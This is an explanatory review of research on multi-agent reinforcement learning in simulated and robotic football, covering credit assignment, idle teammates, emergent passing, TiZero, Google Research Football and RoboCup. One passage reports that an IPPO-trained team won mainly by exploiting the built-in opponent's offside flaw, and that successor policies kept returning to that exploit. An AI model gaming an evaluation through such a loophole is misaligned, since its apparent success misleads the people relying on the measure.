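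This doesn't work for getting open, because two keepers move at the same time. If the ball goes to one of them, it isn't clear what reward the other should get, since its run may have drawn a taker away or achieved nothing. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone therefore used one shared policy for getting open and judged it by the team's result. The policy was a small neural network that rated 25 positions on the pitch, and each keeper without the ball moved towards the highest-rated one. The training program tested 20 versions of the network at a time, running each for 125 episodes to measure how long the team kept the ball, and based the next 20 on the best five.

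| Passing | Getting open | Average time in possession |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Hand-written | 16.7 seconds |
| Hand-written | Learned | 16.9 seconds |
| Learned | Hand-written | 14.9 seconds |
| Learned | Learned | 13.0 seconds |

The team reward was enough to learn off-ball movement about as good as the hand-written routine; the difference between 16.7 and 16.9 seconds could easily be chance. Learning both skills was harder because each skill changes the conditions in which the other has to work. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone therefore held one skill fixed while they trained the other, then switched. When they searched for both policies at once and judged them by possession time, the team never did significantly better than random play.

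The two skills also adapted to each other. The movement policy that kept the ball for 16.9 seconds had trained with the hand-written passer, while movement policies that had trained with a learned passer kept it for only 11.8 seconds when paired with the hand-written one. A player's worth to the team therefore depended heavily on which teammates it had trained with.

### Two attackers at a free kick

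*Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a 2 Versus 2 Free-Kick Task* (Catacora Ocana, Riccio and colleagues, 2019) compared independent players with a single controller for the whole attack. Two simulated humanoid robots had 20 seconds to score against a defender and a goalkeeper that followed hand-written rules. The defender started between the ball and the goal, blocking the direct shot. Each attacker could walk or kick using ready-made movements.

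The "independent" attackers were two copies of one policy. Each received its own shaping reward for approaching the ball and for moving it towards a teammate or the goal, and both received a reward of 20 for a goal. The joint learner was one network that chose both attackers' actions and received a single team reward with similar terms.

The joint learner found a perfect scoring solution in six of ten training runs, and the independent learners did so in two of ten. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one comparison in six. The evidence is stronger if partial success counts, because two more joint runs scored in 52% and 78% of attempts, while the other eight independent runs never scored in testing. That widens the gap to eight runs against two, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance in only about one comparison in forty.

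The successful attacks also differed in when the receiver moved. With the joint learner, it set off towards the ball's path as its teammate passed, whereas an independent receiver waited for the pass and then went looking for the ball. This difference probably comes more from the single controller, which decides on the pass and the run together, than from the reward. But Catacora Ocana and colleagues changed both at once, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

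When the independent learners got stuck, the attacker further from the ball walked towards it but never kicked. Catacora Ocana and colleagues think it was rarely close enough for a kick to help. So a player can stop contributing even when it has its own reward.

### How a teammate becomes idle

Hausknecht (2016), in *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a plainer case of an idle agent in Half Field Offense. A single controller for two attackers facing an empty goal learned to use only one of them. Sunehag and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simple task. In both cases, an agent goes idle for the same reason that the weaker scorer stops shooting.

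Suppose attackers A and B both start as beginners, and A happens to score a few times. Training reinforces whatever A did, and soon A scores in 60% of attacks when B keeps out of the way. B still can't control the ball, and when it joins in, it gets in A's way and the team scores in only 40% of attacks. B therefore learns to stand aside and gets no more practice with the ball. A keeps improving until it scores in 90% of attacks alone, so a clumsy attempt by B now lowers the team's scoring rate even more. Two skilled attackers might have scored in 95% of attacks, but to reach that rate, B would have to keep practicing through a long period of making the team worse.

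More accurate credit assignment does not solve this problem. If standing aside is the default, B's difference reward at the start is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for joining in and zero for standing aside. This correctly measures B's contribution at its current level of skill, but it leaves out the value of practice. Because the difference reward is less noisy than the team reward, B would probably learn to stand aside sooner.

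Sharing experience helps more directly. If A and B are copies of one network, B gains A's skill as soon as A acquires it, so B's attempts no longer hold the team back. Hausknecht found that shared network layers encouraged both attackers to take part, although one could have done the job alone. Keeping the networks separate but training both on the two players' pooled experiences left the smallest gap in performance between them. But when Hausknecht added a defender, the attackers never learned to pass under either kind of sharing, although they scored reasonably often through individual attacks.

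A single controller left one attacker idle in Hausknecht's game but did better than independent learners at the free kick. One likely reason is that a lone attacker could score into the empty goal in Hausknecht's game, while the free-kick defender blocked the direct shot and made relying on one player less rewarding. The free-kick robots also had ready-made kicks, while Hausknecht's players had to choose the power and direction of every movement.

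### Separating the reward from the network

Of these studies, only Balch's changed the reward without changing how the players learned. The studies' results support the claim that a team reward can produce specialists, but only when the players have separate policies. If Balch's four robots had shared one policy, their social entropy would have been zero under either reward. Each robot knew only whether it was behind the ball, so every robot behind it would have followed the same rule, and none of them could have stayed back while another attacked.

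With richer observations, players that share a network can do different things at the same time. Keepers that share a getting-open policy run to different places because they start from different places. But these differences disappear when the situation changes, and a keeper becomes the passer as soon as it receives the ball. When a team needs lasting roles, Sunehag and colleagues recommend giving each player an identifying label as an extra input, so that one network can learn a different behaviour for each label. Later methods reward players directly for behaving differently from one another.

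Separate networks allow players to specialize, but they also allow a player to stay idle, because one player's progress no longer helps the other. Social entropy, the usual measure of variety, doesn't distinguish these outcomes. It is 1, the highest possible value for two players, whether a striker is paired with a good goalkeeper or with a player who stands still.

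## How did simulated humanoid players move from chasing the ball to playing as a team?

DeepMind's two-a-side players crowded around the ball early in training. Later they spread out and passed to each other, although they received no reward for doing so. Liu and colleagues reported this in 2019 for players with simple bodies, and in 2021 for humanoids, in a study published in a journal in 2022. The early crowding is easier to explain than the later spreading out, because players were rewarded for running at the ball. A reward that also favoured being near the ball had turned Balch's robots into four forwards.

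### Two levels of credit

Each player learned from four rewards. It gained a point when its team scored and lost one when its team conceded. It also earned two shaping rewards, one for its own speed towards the ball and one for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. The reward for the ball's speed doesn't depend on who kicked it, so a player earns it for a teammate's shot as well. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to raise a weighted total:

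J = E[ Σⱼ αⱼ (rⱼ,₀ + γⱼ rⱼ,₁ + γⱼ² rⱼ,₂ + …) ]

Here αⱼ is the weight of reward j, and γⱼ is its discount. Giving each reward its own discount lets a player look further ahead for some rewards than for others. The simple players acted every 0.05 seconds, so with a discount of 0.95, a reward one second away counts for 36% of its full value, and one ten seconds away counts for almost nothing. With a discount of 0.999, a reward ten seconds away still counts for 82%. A player can run at the ball for immediate reward and still value a goal several passes away.

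Population-based training, a slower outer loop, chose the reward weights and discounts based on match results. In 2019 it used Elo ratings, a chess system that predicts how often one player will beat another. Suppose an agent's settings heavily reward speed towards the ball. The agent collects plenty of reward but gets in its teammates' way and loses matches. Reinforcement learning can't correct this, because the agent's reward is already high. But its rating drops, and it eventually copies the network and about half the settings of an agent that wins more often.

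The outer loop largely avoids having to divide a result between teammates. The simple players had random partners, so an agent's rating averaged over good and bad partners. Humanoid teammates shared a policy, so the result was credited to that policy, as in the program search of Sałustowicz and colleagues. In both games, the lower level still had to assign credit to particular kicks and runs.

In the 2019 population, the weight on speed towards the ball soon fell relative to the others. The weight on conceding a goal shrank almost to zero and later recovered, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. They also came to look further ahead for goals and the ball's progress towards goal, and less far ahead for their own speed towards the ball. Liu and colleagues argue that these adjustments kept the shaping rewards from spoiling the players' behaviour. They didn't test this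 directly, because they never trained players with fixed weights on these rewards. The weight on chasing the ball may have fallen because better players no longer needed that reward.

### Training the humanoids

The simple players could train on football from the start because they had only three controls. Liu and colleagues trained the humanoids, which had 56 joints to control, in three stages.

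The first stage taught the players to move like humans, using an hour and three quarters of motion-capture recordings of people playing football, cut into 1,245 short clips. A separate policy learned to imitate each clip, and the researchers trained one network, the motor module, to reproduce the behaviour of all these policies. The motor module takes the body's current state and 60 numbers that describe an intended movement, and sets the joints accordingly. From then on, the players chose those 60 numbers instead of controlling the joints directly, so random choices tended to produce something like a step or a turn rather than a twitch.

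In the second stage, single players practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant target. The researchers turned the best player at each drill into a *drill prior*, a policy that has the skill but isn't given the drill's target. The dribbling prior, for example, dribbles without a set destination.

Only the third stage had teammates and opponents. Sixteen agents played two-a-side football, with a penalty for moving in ways that resembled none of the four drill priors. A player could avoid most of the penalty by staying close to any one prior, so it could switch between them during a match. None of the drills involved a teammate, but kicking to a distant target requires much of the same physical skill as passing.

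The third stage lasted 80 billion steps of 30 milliseconds, or about 76 years of simulated play. It took six weeks of real time on 4,096 processors that simulated matches, 128 servers that ran the policies and a 16-core machine that trained them.

### From crowding to spreading out

Liu and colleagues measured crowding with a statistic they call *division of labour*:

D = 1 − P(both teammates within 2 m of the ball) / P(at least one within 2 m)

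If at least one of the two teammates is close to the ball 60% of the time, and both are close 9% of the time, then D = 1 − 0.09/0.60 = 0.85. A team whose players always go to the ball together scores 0.

During roughly the first 24 hours of training, or 1.5 billion steps, the players learned to run, win the ball and get up after falling. After six hours they recovered from 80% of their falls. Their division-of-labour score fell during the first 24 hours because both teammates went for the ball, then rose above 0.85 by the end of training. The simple players went through the same sequence. The share of time they spent at least five metres apart fell and then rose, while their average speed towards the ball rose and then fell.

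The humanoids' rewards may have contributed more to the shift towards team play than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe their shaping rewards as short-sighted and as not directly encouraging coordination. But a humanoid earned the reward for speed towards the ball only while it was the nearer of the two teammates. The other player could gain from chasing only by getting there first, and otherwise lost nothing by running upfield. In the 2019 study, every player earned this reward wherever its teammate was, and the players still spread out eventually. The nearest-player rule therefore isn't necessary for the shift, though it may have made the shift faster or more complete.

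Like Balch's social entropy, division of labour (D) can't be used to tell a well-organised team from one with an idle agent. D would be close to 1 if one player chased every ball while the other stood in a far corner. The case for teamwork depends on whether the players took account of each other and whether the off-ball player was doing anything useful.

The researchers tested the first of these with *counterfactual policy divergence*. They took a game situation, moved one object b, such as the ball or a teammate, to a random place on the pitch, and measured how much the player's choice of action changed:

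CPD(b) = E[ KL( π(· | b moved) ‖ π(· | b where it was) ) ]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, can show how much a humanoid's policy changes when an object is moved. By this measure, after about five hours of training, moving the ball changed the policy 40 times as much as moving the humanoid's teammate and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. By the end of training, the ball's influence was less than five times the teammate's and about ten times an opponent's.

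The simple players became similarly sensitive to where their teammate was, even though their bodies passed through one another. Their sensitivity therefore can't come from avoiding collisions, which could produce the same effect in players that do bump into each other. The ball's influence on the simple players peaked early, and the influence of other players grew from about five billion steps, when they also began to spread out. The teammate influenced them more than either opponent did alone.

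Liu and colleagues also looked for evidence of what the humanoids kept track of. They trained simple classifiers to predict facts about the game from a player's internal memory, and others to predict the same facts from its raw observations. The classifiers using memory were 84% accurate at predicting whether the teammate was the player nearest the ball, compared with 62% for those using observations and 50% for guessing. They were less accurate than those using observations at predicting whether the teammate had fallen over, at 79% compared with 87%. The network had made it easier to tell who was nearest the ball, which a player needs to know when deciding whether to go for it.

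### Passing and positioning

By the end of training, about 6% of the humanoids' touches were passes of at least five metres, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than ten metres. The 6% looks low partly because a dribbling player touches the ball many times. The simple players' total passes stayed flat throughout training, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance. Both studies counted a pass whenever two teammates touched the ball one after the other, whether or not the first intended it.

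To judge what the off-ball player was doing, Liu and colleagues borrowed a measure from the analysis of human football, *off-ball scoring opportunity*. For each place on the pitch, it multiplies three probabilities:

P(the ball goes there) × P(the player controls it there) × P(a goal follows from there)

If these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the opportunity is worth 0.06. A player in front of goal whom no pass can reach has a value close to zero, and so does an unmarked player too far out to shoot. The researchers calculated this value for the receivers of long passes at the moment the teammate kicked the ball. It rose substantially during training, although no reward depended on it.

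However, the researchers refitted the model at each stage of training, using the players' running speeds, passing speeds and scoring records at that stage. A player standing in the same place could therefore get a higher value later in training just because the players had become faster and better at shooting. The rise reflects both better positioning and better individual skill, and the published figures don't show how much comes from each.

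Staged situations provide a cleaner test. In 2019 Liu and colleagues gave one player the ball, put both opponents in the middle of the pitch in front of it, and placed its teammate on the left or the right. They ran 100 trials of five seconds with the same agent at two points in its training:

| Training | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | Left | 0 | 100 |
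| 5 billion steps | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion steps | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion steps | Right | 56 | 27 |

The change is large on both sides, and it included some exchanges in which the first player passed, ran on and received the ball back. At least some of the 31 early passes must have been accidents, because the researchers observed that at this stage the player always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. The later counts probably include a few accidental passes as well.

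The humanoid version of the test measured only the direction of the passer's first kick. The passer started deep in its own half, its teammate waited on one wing near the halfway line, and two defenders stood in the middle. A trial scored 1 if the kick sent the ball forwards and towards the teammate's side, 0 if it went forwards to the other side, and 0.5 if it went backwards or a defender touched the ball first. A passer that ignored its teammate would average 50%. The humanoids fell below that early in training and reached 60% by the end, a modest preference for the teammate's side.

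Liu and colleagues suggest that the early players kept out of each other's way because they weren't yet coordinating. The players' predictions about scoring changed in the same direction as their kicks. For about the first ten hours of training, both the passer and the receiver predicted fewer goals when the ball travelled towards the receiver. By the end, they predicted more goals when it travelled to the receiver's side, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.4.

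### Which rewards produced the teamwork?

Liu and colleagues attribute the humanoids' teamwork to competition. The players had to beat improving opponents, and teams that cooperated won more often. They compared four versions of the training, each with three separate populations of 16:

| Rewards | Drill priors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and the two shaping rewards | Yes | Best, and similar in all three populations |
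| The same, plus rewards for passing and spreading out | Yes | Good, but worse overall |
| Goals only | Yes | Very poor |
| Goals and the two shaping rewards | No | Poor, and varied widely |

Players rewarded only for goals learned to score, but they moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall, even with the drill priors and an outer loop that selected for winning. Without the drill priors, players picked up bad movement habits, such as rolling along the ground. Competition therefore produced teamwork only when players had other help learning to move and handle the ball.

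The second row of the table, for players trained with two extra rewards, is more surprising. One reward went to a player for kicking the ball towards its teammate, and the other went to the team for spreading out to control more of the pitch. These players ran, got up and controlled the ball about as well as the standard ones, and most of the other measures hardly changed. But the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower, and the teams were weaker.

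The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the rewards conflicted. A player near goal with a chance to shoot could now earn reward by passing instead, and a player who should have run to the ball could earn reward by holding its position. The other is that the outer loop had too many settings to tune with only 16 agents. Besides settings such as the learning rate, the standard version already had 13 to tune: four reward weights, four discounts, four weights for the drill priors and the strength of the penalty for departing from those priors. The two new rewards raised that number to 17.

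The two explanations complement each other. The conflict between rewards explains the harm, and the small population explains why it persisted, because an effective search would have reduced the new rewards' weights to nearly zero and recovered the standard result. A larger population would have tested the second explanation, but every population had 16 agents. The experiment is good evidence that these two rewards did not help in this setup, but weaker evidence against rewarding cooperation in general, since a designer might choose better rewards or set their weights by hand.

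The claim about competition is harder to assess because all four versions of the training included competition. Across these versions, agents that passed more often and farther tended to have higher ratings. This may only reflect how well the players could move, since an agent that rolls along the ground is bad at both passing and winning.

Teamwork might also have come second because it depends on physical skill. A player can't pass ten metres before learning to kick, and making a run doesn't help if teammates can't pass accurately enough to reach the runner. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the simple players had very little to learn about controlling their bodies and still went through a period of crowding the ball.

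The measured players also may not have been typical. The humanoid statistics came from the three best agents in a population, over 300 matches of 90 seconds, and the published error bars cover variation between those matches, not between training runs. All three standard populations became similarly strong, but they may not all have learned to cooperate in the same way. For the simple players, the researchers repeated one configuration three times to see how the settings evolved, and the probe results came from a single agent. The resources needed for training make further repetition difficult. With two players a side, once one goes to the ball, only one other player is left to organise. A larger team must also decide who supports the attack, who stays back and which of several teammates should receive the ball.

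### Learned team play on real robots

Four-legged robots have since learned to pass without a reward for passing. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained two attackers to play against one defender. Like the humanoids, the robots learned to move first. Separate policies learned to walk, dribble and kick, and a higher-level policy then chose a skill and one of eight directions five times a second. Both attackers used the same network. Attackers and defenders took turns training against earlier versions of each other.

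The attackers' play became more elaborate as the defenders improved. In one attack midway through training, the player with the ball waited until the defender came towards it, while its teammate moved ahead to receive the pass and shoot. In a later attack, the teammate blocked the defender's path before receiving the ball. Su and colleagues also gave early players a skill for stopping a pass, but the policy stopped using it because turning to face the passer and then back towards goal took longer than running onto the moving ball.

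The researchers then ran the policies on three real robots on a ten-by-eight-metre pitch. Each robot found the ball with its own laser scanner, made its own decisions and broadcast its position to the others. Two attackers passed and scored against a defender that always walked towards the ball. In another game, a robot passed to a human teammate, who scored.

These robots end up playing as a team, as DeepMind's players did, but it isn't clear that they start by chasing the ball. Su and colleagues describe examples of passing but don't count passes or measure whether the attackers crowded around the ball early in training. Their rewards also made crowding less likely. Only the attacker nearest the ball earned a reward for approaching it, and the penalty for getting too close to another robot was ten times as large. The attackers did train against a ball-chasing opponent, but its behavior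 was written by hand.

The result suggests that passing can emerge without selecting reward weights by match results, because these weights stayed fixed. But two attackers against one defender is an easier case, since the defender can't cover both. The attackers won 89% of simulated games against the ball-chasing defender from the starting positions used in training, and 69% when they started from a wider range of positions.

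Recent football research on real humanoids has concentrated on individual skills. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to move, dribble, trap and kick, and ran it on a single robot that relied on an external camera system to locate the ball. Learning from human movement clearly helped, as it had for DeepMind's players. In simulation, their policy succeeded in 90% of dribbling trials, while one trained with the same rewards but no human movement data never succeeded. Outside football, *Heave-Ho* (2026) trains pairs of identical humanoids to carry things together without communicating, a task with no obvious equivalent of chasing the ball.

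*B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest humanoid team in its size class at RoboCup 2026. Its robots learned to walk, kick and get up through reinforcement learning, but hand-written rules determined where they stood and when they passed. The team won every football event it entered that year and took part in the first eleven-a-side match between humanoid robots. To prevent crowding, the robots estimate which of them could get into position behind the ball soonest, and that one goes. A robot already playing the ball gets a small advantage so that they don't keep swapping. The others hold their positions, and the robot that leaves to play the ball keeps its place in the formation, so no teammate moves across to fill it. Hasselbring and colleagues found that this spread the players out enough to make passing useful. They set the rule to err towards sending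 two robots to the ball because otherwise it would sometimes send none.

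## What limits learning in full eleven-a-side matches?

In an eleven-a-side game, ten players on the attacking team are away from the ball, compared with one in a two-a-side game, and most of what they do never shows in the score. Learned teams in Google Research Football normally control the ten outfield players and leave the goalkeeper to a hand-written rule. Over the 3,000 steps of a match, those ten players make 30,000 choices. Teams early in training hardly ever score. Even one of the strongest teams in the simulator, trained by Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) in *TiZero*, averaged only 3.4 goals per match, or one for roughly every 8,800 choices.

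Most of these teams learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each update. A critic network predicts the team's future reward, so an action can earn credit before a goal is scored. If the prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.15 after a pass, the pass receives credit of about 0.05. This helps to identify when something good happened but not who was responsible, because the prediction rises for all ten players at once. A left-back holding a useful position receives the same 0.05 as one running towards the corner flag, and training can distinguish the two only by averaging over a great many matches.

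The length of a match also makes learning harder. A discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to a goal 500 steps away, while a factor of 0.999 requires the critic to predict much further ahead.

Researchers had already encountered milder versions of these problems in RoboCup, when methods from Keepaway struggled with the four attackers of Half Field Offense. Qin and colleagues point to rarer rewards, a larger range of situations and actions, and more complicated coordination.

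### Copying a single expert

In *TiKick*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) got round the shortage of goals by training one shared network to imitate recorded play. The recordings came from 21,947 matches that the program WeKick played against itself. WeKick won a 2020 competition with more than 1,000 entrants, in which each entry controlled one player at a time.

At each step, these recordings gave a good choice for only one player, usually the one nearest the ball, so they contained no example of ten players acting as a team. When Huang and colleagues applied a policy copied from those choices to all ten, the players all huddled around the ball. Huang and colleagues therefore added a twentieth action, which hands a player over to the game's own hand-written controller, and used it as the label for the other nine players. Because nine labels in ten were now this action, the network tended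 to choose it for everybody. To correct this, they gave the rarer actions more weight and penalised the network for handing over the player who should have been active.

They also ignored matches in which the total reward was below 3, and gave extra weight to moments after which the team did better than a critic had predicted. That weight was the same for all ten players, so the method did not divide the credit between them.

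The finished team won 94.4% of 500 matches against the built-in opponent. Plain imitation, with the hand-over action but none of the corrections, won 83.4%, so most of the team's strength came from the recordings and the hand-written controller. TiKick is weak evidence that off-ball play can be learned, because its players could leave it to the controller. Huang and colleagues don't report the training time.

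### Starting close to goal

TiZero learned without recordings or the hand-over action. Lin and colleagues made goals more frequent by training the team through ten levels of increasing difficulty. At the lowest level, the players and the ball started close to the opponents' goal, and the opponents were slow and tired quickly, so even unskilled players sometimes scored. Once the team did well enough, the next level moved the start further back and strengthened the opponents, who used the policy learned at the previous level.

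After reaching the full game, the team trained against its own earlier versions. At first it played the latest saved version 80% of the time and older ones otherwise. Later it played the whole collection, with each opponent chosen with probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the team's chance of beating that opponent. An opponent it beats half the time (weight 0.25) therefore comes up 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten (weight 0.01).

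All ten players received the same reward. They earned 1 for a goal, 0.05 for a successful pass in the build-up to a goal, and 0.0001 for each step in possession. They lost 1 for conceding and 0.001 for bunching together or leaving the pitch. Keeping the ball for an entire match would earn only 0.3, less than a single goal.

Lin and colleagues also changed the learning method. PPO normally limits how far each player's policy can move in one update. It divides the new probability of the action the player took by the old one, and gives no further encouragement once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. TiZero applies the limit to the product of all ten ratios:

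r = (π₁ new / π₁ old) × … × (π₁₀ new / π₁₀ old)

If each of the ten players becomes 2% more likely to repeat its action, each ratio is only 1.02, but the product of all ten is 1.22, which is outside the range. This *joint objective* prevents ten small changes from adding up to a large change in how the team plays. It doesn't divide the credit either, since all ten players still learn from a single estimate of how well the team did.

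Training TiZero took 45 days on 800 processors and two A100 graphics chips. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, TiZero won 85% of its matches, TiKick won 54% and the hardest built-in opponent won 16%. TiZero also averaged 19 passes per match to TiKick's 7, and twice as many assists. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of teamwork, which seems fair. But TiZero was rewarded for passing and penalized for crowding, so its passing can't be credited to competition alone. DeepMind's humanoids learned to pass and spread out without either incentive.

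It's also hard to say which ingredient mattered most. After the ten levels the team was still slightly weaker than the built-in opponent, so most of its eventual lead came from the later self-play. But Lin and colleagues tested the joint objective mainly in a cooking game and a simple world of moving particles, and the self-play scheme on noughts and crosses and a small version of Connect Four. TiZero also has weaknesses, which Samvelyan (2024) later searched for systematically in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

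### Independent learners against the built-in opponent

Much simpler training proved enough to beat the built-in opponent. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, beat its hardest version by training from scratch with *independent PPO* (IPPO), in which each player learns as if its teammates were part of the environment. The players still pooled their experience through a shared network, but their reward depended only on goals scored and conceded. Training used no recordings, no graded series of easier games and no division of credit among players.

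With 100 simulated matches running at once, the team reached an 80% win rate in about 16 hours. With 250 matches and eight graphics chips, it took about five hours. Each round of training lasted around 70 seconds and collected 3,000 steps from every match, so the total was roughly 200 million steps. The 2 million steps reported in the abstract seem to come from only one of the parallel matches.

Whether this worked depended on some apparently small choices. The team did very badly with the simulator's standard description of the pitch, which gives each player 115 numbers, mostly absolute positions and directions. It learned well when Song and colleagues added the positions of other players relative to the player choosing an action, and details of the nearest teammate and opponent. Training was also most reliable when future rewards were not discounted.

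With a discount factor of 0.995, one run failed because the critic's value estimates kept falling as the team conceded goals. Reducing the penalty for conceding to a fifth of the reward for scoring fixed the problem. Selection among the agents in DeepMind's 2019 population had temporarily produced a similar change.

The team won largely by exploiting a flaw in how the built-in opponent handles offside, so its win rate doesn't show that it played well. Song and colleagues then tried to train better teams by building a population of policies, training each new one against a mixture of earlier ones. New policies kept returning to the same exploit as long as the built-in opponent was in the mixture, so the researchers had to remove that opponent.

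They also tried rewarding passes, but players made many unnecessary ones that lost the ball. Training against a team that pressed hard worked better, and players learned to pass even when they were rewarded only for goals. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that competition can teach cooperation, and shows that the kind of opponent matters. But training was slow, and in its later stages each new generation took one or two days.

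### A full RoboCup match

Learned teams have done far worse in full RoboCup 2D matches. Qin and colleagues trained all eleven players, including the goalkeeper, against HELIOS-base, a public hand-written team. They used IPPO and a close relative called MAPPO, whose critic sees the full state of the game during training. They trained each method three times, for 30 million steps each time, and then tested it in 150 matches. MAPPO lost by an average of 12.83 goals and IPPO by 12.71. Players choosing actions at random lost by 19.47, so both methods learned something, but almost all of the improvement came from conceding fewer goals. MAPPO scored two goals in its 150 matches and IPPO scored three.

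These players didn't have to learn how to kick. When a player chose a type of pass, HELIOS-base's code picked the receiver and made the kick. HELIOS-base also uses formations to position its players, but Qin and colleagues replaced that part with short moves in four directions. The learned team therefore started with many of its opponent's skills on the ball but had to learn off-ball positioning from scratch.

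To supplement the rare goals, Qin and colleagues added a reward based on *expected possession value*, an estimate of how likely the current possession is to end in a goal. They took a published map of these values, derived from professional matches, which divides the pitch into 1,600 cells. When one of the team's players has the ball within reach, the whole team receives

reward = α × max(0, V − M)

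Here V is the value of the cell containing the ball, M is the highest value the team has reached so far in the episode, and α is a weight, set to 1 in full matches. If M is 0.05 and the team brings the ball to a cell worth 0.08, every player receives 0.03. As with Google Research Football's checkpoint reward, returning to that cell later adds nothing, and a goal gives the remaining reward, which here is the difference between M and the map's maximum of 0.57.

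The map suits the simulator reasonably well. Qin and colleagues had HELIOS-base play itself 510 times, and possessions passing through the lowest-valued tenth of the cells led to a goal about 1% of the time, compared with 10% for the highest-valued tenth. But the reward depends only on where the ball is. A player whose run opens up space gets no reward unless the ball then moves forward, and even then gets no more than any teammate.

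The possession-value reward made a large difference in short attacking scenes. The table shows the share of attempts that ended in a goal after 5 million steps, when players had both this reward and a filter that removed unsuitable actions. QMIX is a value-decomposition method.

| Scene | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Option (a teammate is available) | 71% | 71% | 29% |
| Passing Lane (the attackers must open a route for the pass) | 55% | 51% | 50% |
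| Compact Defense (the defenders stay close together) | 32% | 31% | 49% |

Without the filter or the possession-value reward, every method scored 1% of the time or less in all three scenes. The filter ruled out impossible actions, but it also forced the player to shoot whenever HELIOS-base's rules classified a shot as possible, so part of the success came from hand-written rules. In the two easier scenes, IPPO did better without the filter as long as it had the possession-value reward, but against the compact defence it needed both.

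The short training run probably explains part of the heavy defeat in full matches. It lasted 30 million steps, or 10,000 matches. Song and colleagues needed about seven times as many steps against an opponent with a serious weakness, in a simulator where every player can see the whole pitch. RoboCup's simulator is also slow. At the speed Qin and colleagues measured with MAPPO and 12 matches in parallel, 200 million steps would take about 15 days.

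However, more of the same training might not have helped much. The learned team faced a full-strength opponent from the first match, with no easier games to start with and no earlier versions of itself to play. It almost never scored, so nearly all its reward consisted of penalties for conceding. In the test matches, the possession-value reward made up less than 0.3% of the total size of the rewards, because the team rarely moved the ball into better positions. A player far from the ball had almost nothing to learn from except conceded goals, most of which it could not have prevented.

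The way Qin and colleagues ran the test matches may have made the defeat look worse too. During training, players chose randomly among directions that seemed about equally good, which roughly preserved the team's shape. In the tests, they always took the most likely action, so a player with a slight preference for one direction kept moving that way. The team also never developed a proper goalkeeper, a problem that TiKick, TiZero and Song and colleagues avoided by letting the game control the goalkeeper. Longer training runs would be needed to tell how much of the margin each cause explains, and Qin and colleagues warn that performance may simply plateau with more training.

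Teams with hand-written strategies still seem to win RoboCup's 2D simulation league. According to RoboCup's *Tournament Champions*, HELIOS won every year from 2022 to 2025, with YuShan second and FRA-UNIted third in 2025. Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues wrote in *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to full 11 vs 11 simulated robotic football* that RoboCup simulation teams relied on hand-written strategies and that only a few used reinforcement learning directly. This describes the league as a whole, and HELIOS may use learning for some of its skills.

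Smit and colleagues built a faster, simpler 2D simulator, which let them train a full team on far less hardware, with one processor and one graphics chip. Their players learned from scratch through self-play and beat a variety of hand-written strategies. Much of RoboCup's difficulty therefore comes from a slow simulator and a strong fixed opponent, although the simpler game also leaves out some of the rules and much of the physical contact.

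### Does dividing the credit help?

TiKick, TiZero and the team that beat the built-in opponent all gave every player the same signal. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct comparison with methods that divide the signal among players, in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*. They trained seven methods on full matches for 100 million steps, using the goal and checkpoint rewards. Two of these, QMIX and QPLEX, divide credit through value decomposition. The multi-agent transformer (MAT) uses one central network to choose all the players' actions in both training and play, and doesn't divide credit. The table gives win rates for five of the methods.

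| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | MAT | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against a defender and goalkeeper | 92% | 90% | 89% | 87% | 82% |
| Corner | 50% | 51% | 71% | 20% | 29% |
| Hard counterattack | 72% | 81% | 87% | 56% | 34% |
| Five-a-side match | 99% | 96% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Eleven-a-side match | 53% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Value decomposition did almost as well as the other methods in the smallest scene but failed completely in full matches. Two methods that update the players one after another, with each update accounting for the changes already made to teammates, won 52% and 50% of eleven-a-side matches, no better than IPPO. MAT did best in the larger tasks, but its players don't choose their actions separately, so its lead may come from sharing information during play.

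This is good evidence that independent learners are hard to beat in a full match, but much weaker evidence against dividing the credit. Besides dividing credit, QMIX and QPLEX estimate the value of every action and reuse old experience, while IPPO adjusts its policy directly using fresh matches. Either difference could explain the zeros. A fairer test would add credit division to IPPO and change nothing else. COMA's counterfactual credit would be a natural method to try, but Song and colleagues didn't include it.

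The opponent may also have made good credit assignment less valuable. Song and colleagues found that every method that learned to play full matches settled on a similar attack, in which one player dribbled through and shot while the others distracted defenders. A team can win that way without learning which of nine teammates made the most useful run. In RoboCup's Compact Defense scene, where attackers have to work together to get through, QMIX had the highest scoring rate. Qin and colleagues trained each method only three times and didn't tune the methods equally, but the result suggests that credit division can help when a small group has to coordinate closely.

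A curriculum isn't necessary either. IPPO beat the built-in opponent without one, though it needed informative inputs and about 200 million steps. The case for easier starting positions and varied opponents is stronger when the aim is a team that plays well against any opponent, as with TiZero, or when untrained agents never score, as in RoboCup. But no study has yet trained the same eleven-a-side team with and without a curriculum, and with and without credit division.

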